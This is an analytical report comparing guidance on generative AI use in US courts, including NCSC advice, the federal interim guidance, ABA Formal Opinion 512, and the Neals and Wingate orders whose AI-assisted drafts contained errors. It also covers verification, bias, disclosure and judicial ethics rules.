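The 2024 guidance cites a Stanford study of Westlaw and Lexis, which showed that tools with access to a legal database still produced false output. The study tested products from 2024, so its results can't be used as error rates for the tools courts buy in 2026.

NCSC's guidance gives no error rate for any current product. Thomson Reuters says in a 2026 report that general consumer tools are much more likely to hallucinate than professional legal ones. This is plausible because legal tools can link their answers to a database of real cases. But Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, and its report draws on 17 interviews, including nine with judges and judicial officers, rather than a test of competing products. A court should ask the vendor for recent test results on questions like those the court handles, and repeat some of the tests itself.

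The judges the consortium interviewed were still encountering false cases in autumn 2025, and two federal judges had to correct filings containing AI errors that year, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

### Shortcuts that need caution

The 2024 guidance lists signs that a lawyer or litigant may have used AI to write a filing. They include cases that nobody can find, formulaic structure, repeated phrases, misused idioms, poor punctuation and a lack of recent citations. Only the missing cases are strong evidence of a problem, and they need correcting whether or not AI wrote the filing. The other signs are weak because lawyers have always written formulaic prose, and people writing in a second language may misuse idioms. Current models also write grammatically, and many can search for recent decisions. A judge who relies on style will miss well-written AI filings and may wrongly suspect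 people who wrote their own.

The consortium also suggests building instructions such as "don't make up case law" into legal tools. This may reduce false citations but can't rule them out. A language model produces true and false citations by the same process of predicting text, so the instruction doesn't give it a way to check whether a case exists. The consortium sensibly recommends links to the underlying sources as well.

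U.S. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of Colorado uses a stronger version of this method. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) describes how she gave an AI tool the federal rules for civil cases, standing orders, and her district's rules. She told it to answer only from a rule, to cite that rule every time, and to say when it didn't know. She can then check each answer against a small set of texts. She acknowledges that such measures don't eliminate the tools' risks.

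NCSC's 2025 manual includes a cost-saving tip that could make output less accurate. Because vendor charges often depend on the amount of text processed, the manual suggests sending only the most relevant five pages of a 50-page document, and says this often maintains quality. But someone has to read the document to know which pages are relevant. If a party raises a filing deadline on page 41, a summary of five other pages will omit the deadline and may still look complete.

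The tip is safe when a user needs one identifiable part, such as a particular exhibit. If a judge will rely on the summary, the court should send the whole document or label the summary with the pages it covers. The same box recommends shortening a prompt to "Summarize for judge", which could remove the kind of instructions Braswell uses to keep answers tied to their sources.

### Bias

AI output can be biased even when its citations are correct. The 2024 guidance advises courts to find out what data a vendor used to train a model, because unrepresentative or incorrect data can skew the results. The consortium tells courts to monitor output for biased language and patterns, set up diverse oversight committees, and compare AI content across similar cases. NCSC's 2025 manual adds that courts should demand "bias audits" from vendors.

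None of these documents explains how to measure bias or how much is too much. A vendor could supply an audit that tests one kind of bias on a few examples, and the court would have no standard for rejecting it. A court could start by running the same prompt several times, changing only a party's name or sex, and comparing the recommendations, tone and level of detail. The court would still have to decide in advance what difference would disqualify a tool.

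One of NCSC's two examples of bias is an example of inaccuracy. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about the airline's bereavement travel policy, but nothing in NCSC's account suggests that the chatbot treated one group of customers worse than another. The mistake is a good reason to check a court's public chatbot for accuracy, but it doesn't help staff recognize bias.

Braswell warns that if a judge asks for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case, the software may draw more on articles written for the defense, because large firms publish more of them. The answer could be skewed this way even if every case in it is real. She prompts the tool for contrary views and for questions that might reveal her own bias. This is sensible, but a judge also needs to compare the answer with both sides' briefs, since the software may present the opposing view weakly.

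### Whether to disclose AI use

The consortium's February 2025 document tells courts to disclose AI assistance to relevant people "when appropriate" but doesn't define when that is. It asks for more openness about high-risk tools and for records of how courts use AI. Any generative AI application for the public must identify itself as such. In August the consortium added that recipients of AI-generated work should have access to relevant information about the tool. These recipients could include parties who receive an AI-assisted order, though the document doesn't mention them specifically.

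The February document also tells users to cite AI output like any other source, and to include the prompt in the citation, to avoid accidental plagiarism. If judges did this whenever they used AI text, they would disclose it every time, not just "when appropriate". Publishing the prompt might also reveal confidential deliberations. A chatbot is not a legal authority, so a judge who finds a case with AI should read the case and cite it directly.

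California's rule is clearer but covers very little. ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* reports that court policies must require disclosure when the final version of a work provided to the public "consists entirely" of AI output. The disclosure must name the AI system. The earlier proposal in Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025) would have required disclosure when AI output made up a "substantial portion" of the work. Under the final wording, a court could avoid disclosure by adding one sentence of its own to an AI-written leaflet.

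The rule doesn't cover the use of AI in deciding cases. For that work, the proposal said only that judges "should consider" disclosing AI use in content they provide to the public. California therefore requires a label on a leaflet written entirely by AI but lets judges decide whether to disclose AI use in a ruling.

The main argument for routine disclosure is that parties can't challenge an influence they don't know about. If an AI summary left out a key part of the record, a party who knew about the summary could ask the judge to check the record again. Disclosure could also support public trust, especially if people would otherwise learn about AI use from an error.

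Braswell and Cyphert oppose mandatory disclosure. Braswell argues that it would discourage judges from experimenting when they need to do so to learn, and she prefers that judges explain their use voluntarily. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, an account of the same webinar, adds that strict rules could lead to "shadow use", in which judges hide their use of AI. A rule covering every use would also produce notices about spellcheck that are of no use to the parties, because everyday software increasingly includes AI.

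These objections are strongest against a rule that covers every use of AI. The chilling effect is a prediction, and judges can hide their AI use where no disclosure rule exists. A narrower rule would avoid many of the trivial notices. A court could require disclosure when AI drafted the reasoning in a ruling or summarized evidence the judge relied on, and exempt proofreading and scheduling. The notice should describe what the tool did and how the judge checked it, because saying only that the judge "used AI" would give the parties little to act on.

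## Comparison with the federal interim guidance and ABA Formal Opinion 512

Two other national documents address many of the same issues as the guidance from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). The federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to its own judges and staff in July 2025. A year earlier, the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how lawyers' existing professional duties apply when they use generative AI. Neither document binds state judges, though Opinion 512 is meant for the lawyers who appear before them.

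### The federal interim guidance

In 2025 Judge Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, set up a task force to recommend AI policies for the federal courts. Its members include judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff. The task force wrote the interim guidance, and the office sent it to the whole federal judiciary on July 31. It was the office's first guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

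The full text of the federal interim guidance is not public. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reported that a judiciary spokesperson refused to share a copy. The judiciary had still not released it by September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Outsiders therefore depend on a four-page letter that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent to Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, on October 21, 2025.

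According to the letter, the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases. Users should review and independently verify everything AI produces, and be extremely careful if they use it on novel legal questions. Both those who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable for the resulting work.

The guidance asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether disclosure fits with confidentiality, local rules and their other duties. It also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools. The guidance also covers procurement, security and education, but Conrad's letter gives almost no detail on them. A state court can't learn from it what terms federal courts demand from vendors or which data federal staff may enter into AI tools.

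"Core judicial functions" is the least clear phrase in the letter. Some uses plainly fall outside it. InternetUA reports that the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check whether appeal papers meet procedural and technical requirements, so that clerks' offices can ask litigants to correct and resubmit them. The Ninth Circuit also uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. Drafting an opinion's reasoning is harder to classify. The letter doesn't mention it, so one judge could treat it as part of deciding the case and another as clerical help.

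Conrad called the guidance temporary, and no permanent guidance appears to have replaced it by December 2026. By September, the task force, led by Judge Sidney Thomas of the Ninth Circuit, had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. It expected to present more over the following year, before the matter goes to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body. In November, federal officials were close to shelving a separate project to write rules for AI in litigation, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

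AI policy in federal chambers still depends largely on the individual judge, so a law clerk who moves between chambers could face opposite rules. The late-2025 survey of federal judges took place four months after the guidance went out. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 24% of respondents had no official AI policy in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited AI, 18% discouraged it without prohibiting it, and a third permitted it. Nearly half said that court administration had not offered them AI training.

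### The Neals and Wingate orders

Conrad's letter accompanied two judges' explanations of faulty court orders. In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case, and an early draft of the opinion went onto the docket on June 30, 2025. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. The July 20 order paused a state law against diversity programs in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

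The errors in the two orders included misquoted state law, references to people who weren't in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants. Grassley wrote to both judges on October 6 and later published their replies (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*). MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* correctly reported that the judiciary released its guidance after the two orders, but the task force already existed, and the guidance went out more than two months before Grassley's inquiry.

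Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025) reported that both judges said the drafts had not gone through their usual review. Defense lawyers pointed out the mistakes in both cases. Neals (2025) explained that the intern had broken a chambers ban on using AI for research and drafting. The judge had announced the ban only orally and has since put it in writing. The faulty opinion stayed on the docket for about three weeks.

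Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft (Wingate, 2025). The printouts would expose an invented case but not an invented quotation from a defendant, so the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the record.

Confidentiality rules would not have prevented either mistake, since both judges said no sealed or private information was involved. A verification rule might not have helped either, because both chambers already had one and did not apply it to these drafts. To address this, a court could have whoever files an order confirm that the final review took place. The Neals case also shows that a ban doesn't remove the need for checking, though one incident is weak evidence of how often bans fail.

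### Formal Opinion 512

The ABA committee published Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024. It interprets the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the template for state ethics rules for lawyers. The opinion is advisory, and a lawyer's binding duties come from the state's rules.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts may first test the tool by comparing its summaries of a smaller set with the documents. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read every remaining contract. Lawyers must not leave legal advice or negotiation to AI alone.

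The committee is stricter about confidentiality. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a "self-learning" tool, one whose later output could reveal that information. The client has to understand the specific risks, and a standard sentence in the contract with the lawyer isn't enough. The committee also warns that a tool used only within one firm could reveal a client's information to colleagues who shouldn't have it.

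Lawyers must tell a client about AI use if the client asks or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. They remain responsible for the accuracy of their court filings and must correct false citations. Some courts also require them to disclose AI use. Managers must set clear policies and make sure staff receive training.

Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, including time spent reviewing AI output. According to a summary by Briefpoint, a legal software company, they may pass on the cost of some AI tools, but others count as overhead.

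Judges can use the parts of Formal Opinion 512 on competence, checking and supervision almost unchanged. The part on client consent doesn't apply, because a judge has no client. A party may agree to let the court upload their own medical records, but can't consent for a juror or a victim, or authorize the upload of the judge's draft opinion. A court therefore has to protect such material through its choice of tools and limits on what staff enter into them.

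The warning about tools within a single firm is useful to courts because a tool that keeps data inside the court system might still show one judge's draft to another judge's staff, or sealed material to a clerk barred from the case by a conflict of interest. Courts should ask vendors whether a tool keeps each user's data from other users in the court as well as from outsiders.

Opinion 512's billing rules don't apply to a judge's own work, but they can matter when a judge reviews a lawyer's fee request, for instance if the lawyer claims six hours for a brief that took one hour with AI.

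### The judge's own ethical rules

State judges follow their state's version of the ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, while federal judges have a separate code. In its August 2024 guidance, the National Center for State Courts applies several rules of the Model Code to AI.

Rule 2.5 requires competence. NCSC says judges should have a basic understanding of AI and of a tool's terms of use, know its risks for research and drafting, and recognize where AI is inappropriate. It also says they should learn to write better prompts, which is useful advice but hard to see as an ethical duty for a judge who doesn't use AI. The ABA's official comment on lawyers' competence mentions technology but its comment on Rule 2.5 doesn't, so NCSC is more accurate when it says the duty "could include" keeping up with technology than when its heading calls technological competence an ethical requirement.

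Rules 2.2 and 2.3 require impartiality and forbid bias. NCSC warns that a judge could violate them by relying on biased AI output, but doesn't say whether this applies to a judge who had no reason to notice the bias. The ABA's comment on Rule 2.2 excuses good-faith errors of fact or law, which could protect such a judge from discipline but wouldn't make the ruling fair to the losing party.

NCSC also cites Rule 2.4, on outside influences, for cases where a judge relies on a program that gives an opinion on legal policy. The rule fits less naturally here because it mainly concerns public pressure and a judge's personal, political or financial interests and relationships. It would apply more clearly if a judge favored a product because of a financial tie to the vendor.

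Rule 2.12 requires judges to supervise their staff, and NCSC says this includes making staff aware of their duty to use AI appropriately. Rule 2.13 requires judges to make appointments impartially and on merit. A judge who uses biased software to screen clerkship applicants could violate this rule and federal employment discrimination law.

### Whether AI output is an improper outside communication

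Rule 2.9 prohibits judges from considering communications about a case outside the presence of the parties or their lawyers, with some exceptions. It also bars them from investigating the facts independently. The National Center for State Courts says AI material could "arguably" count as outside information improperly introduced into a judge's decision. If all AI output did, a judge could hardly use the software on a pending case without telling the parties.

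A law clerk's memo is also a private communication to the judge about the case. Rule 2.9 permits it because judges may consult court staff, as long as they try to avoid facts outside the record and make the decision themselves. AI software isn't court staff, so this exception doesn't literally cover it. But an AI summary of the filings serves the same purpose as a clerk's summary and uses the same material. If the software invents a fact, that is a serious accuracy problem, but the judge can fix it by checking the summary against the record. Treating the summary as a prohibited private communication would add little protection.

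An AI tool that finds relevant cases can also be compared to a legal database. Judges have always researched the law without notifying the parties, and the tool helps with the same work. The judge can read the cases and cite them in the ruling, where the parties can challenge them.

The argument becomes stronger if a judge describes the dispute to an AI tool and asks who should win. Rule 2.9 allows judges to get written advice from a disinterested legal expert only if they notify the parties first and let them respond. A tailored AI answer is more like that advice than a textbook page. However, the parties can't investigate a chatbot for conflicts of interest as they could a person, and a broad reading of the rule would also cover AI answers in ordinary research products. Neals says AI features in common research tools are now unavoidable. Judges should still avoid asking for a verdict, for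 the same reason they should decide a case before requesting a draft.

The clearest violation is using a chatbot to search the open web for information about disputed facts. Suppose the parties in a car accident case disagree about whether a driver could see a stop sign at night. If the judge asks a chatbot about the intersection and it finds a news article describing a broken streetlight, the judge has investigated the facts, and neither side has had a chance to question the article. Using an ordinary search engine would be the same violation, so it doesn't matter whether AI output is a "communication". The main exception is for facts that a court may accept without evidence, such as the day of the week on a certain date.

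NCSC's concern is therefore well founded for outside facts but weak for ordinary legal research and summaries of the record. Turning off web search reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a language model can also repeat facts from its training data. Secure tools carry the same risk because confidentiality settings control where the judge's information goes and don't limit what the model adds. Judges should trace every fact in an AI-assisted draft to the record.

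### How the three sets of advice compare

The table combines NCSC's 2024 guidance with the later advice from its consortium. The federal column relies on Conrad's letter.

| Question | NCSC and its consortium | Federal interim guidance | Opinion 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mainly state judges, staff and court leaders | All federal judges and judiciary staff | Lawyers |
| Force | Advice, unless a court adopts it | Temporary suggestions | Advisory reading of model rules |
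| What people may not delegate | Decisions about liberty, family, health or housing; judging witnesses' credibility | Core judicial functions, including deciding cases | Work that requires a lawyer's own judgment |
| Confidential data | Keep it out of tools that may reuse it | Covered, but details not public | Get informed consent before using a self-learning tool |
| Verification | Expert review, with spot checks possible later for some tasks | Independently verify all output | Depends on the tool and task |
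| Bias | Presume it is likely, monitor output and ask for audits | Not mentioned in the letter | Biased training data can produce discriminatory results |
| Disclosure | "When appropriate" | Consider whether and to whom | To clients in some situations, and to courts that require it |
| Supervision | Judges supervise staff; a committee oversees AI | Users and approvers are accountable | Managers set policies and ensure training |

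Under all three sets of guidance, people are responsible for work they do with AI, even when the software makes the mistake. AI may assist with professional work but shouldn't replace professional judgment. NCSC's consortium is the most specific about this limit because it names types of decisions that AI should never make.

The three documents differ most on verification. The federal advice to verify all output is the strictest, and it is the right rule for citations and facts in a court order. It is less practical for a clerk sorting 5,000 old files by case type. The ABA committee's method of testing the tool on a sample is more useful for that task, provided mistakes are easy to correct and don't affect anyone's rights.

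Opinion 512 has the clearest test for when to disclose AI use, which is whether AI will influence a significant decision. The test could be adapted for judges, who would tell the parties if AI had influenced the reasoning in a ruling. No rule in the Model Code expressly requires this, and neither NCSC nor the federal letter goes that far. The test would also be hard to apply to a judge who read an AI summary and then the full record, since even the judge may not know which had more influence.

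NCSC's guidance offers the most help with bias, though it gives no way to measure it. The unpublished text of the federal guidance may also cover bias. Judges who want a public document written for both state and federal courts can also consult *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines in *The Sedona Conference Journal* that gives general, non-technical advice to judges and those who work with them.
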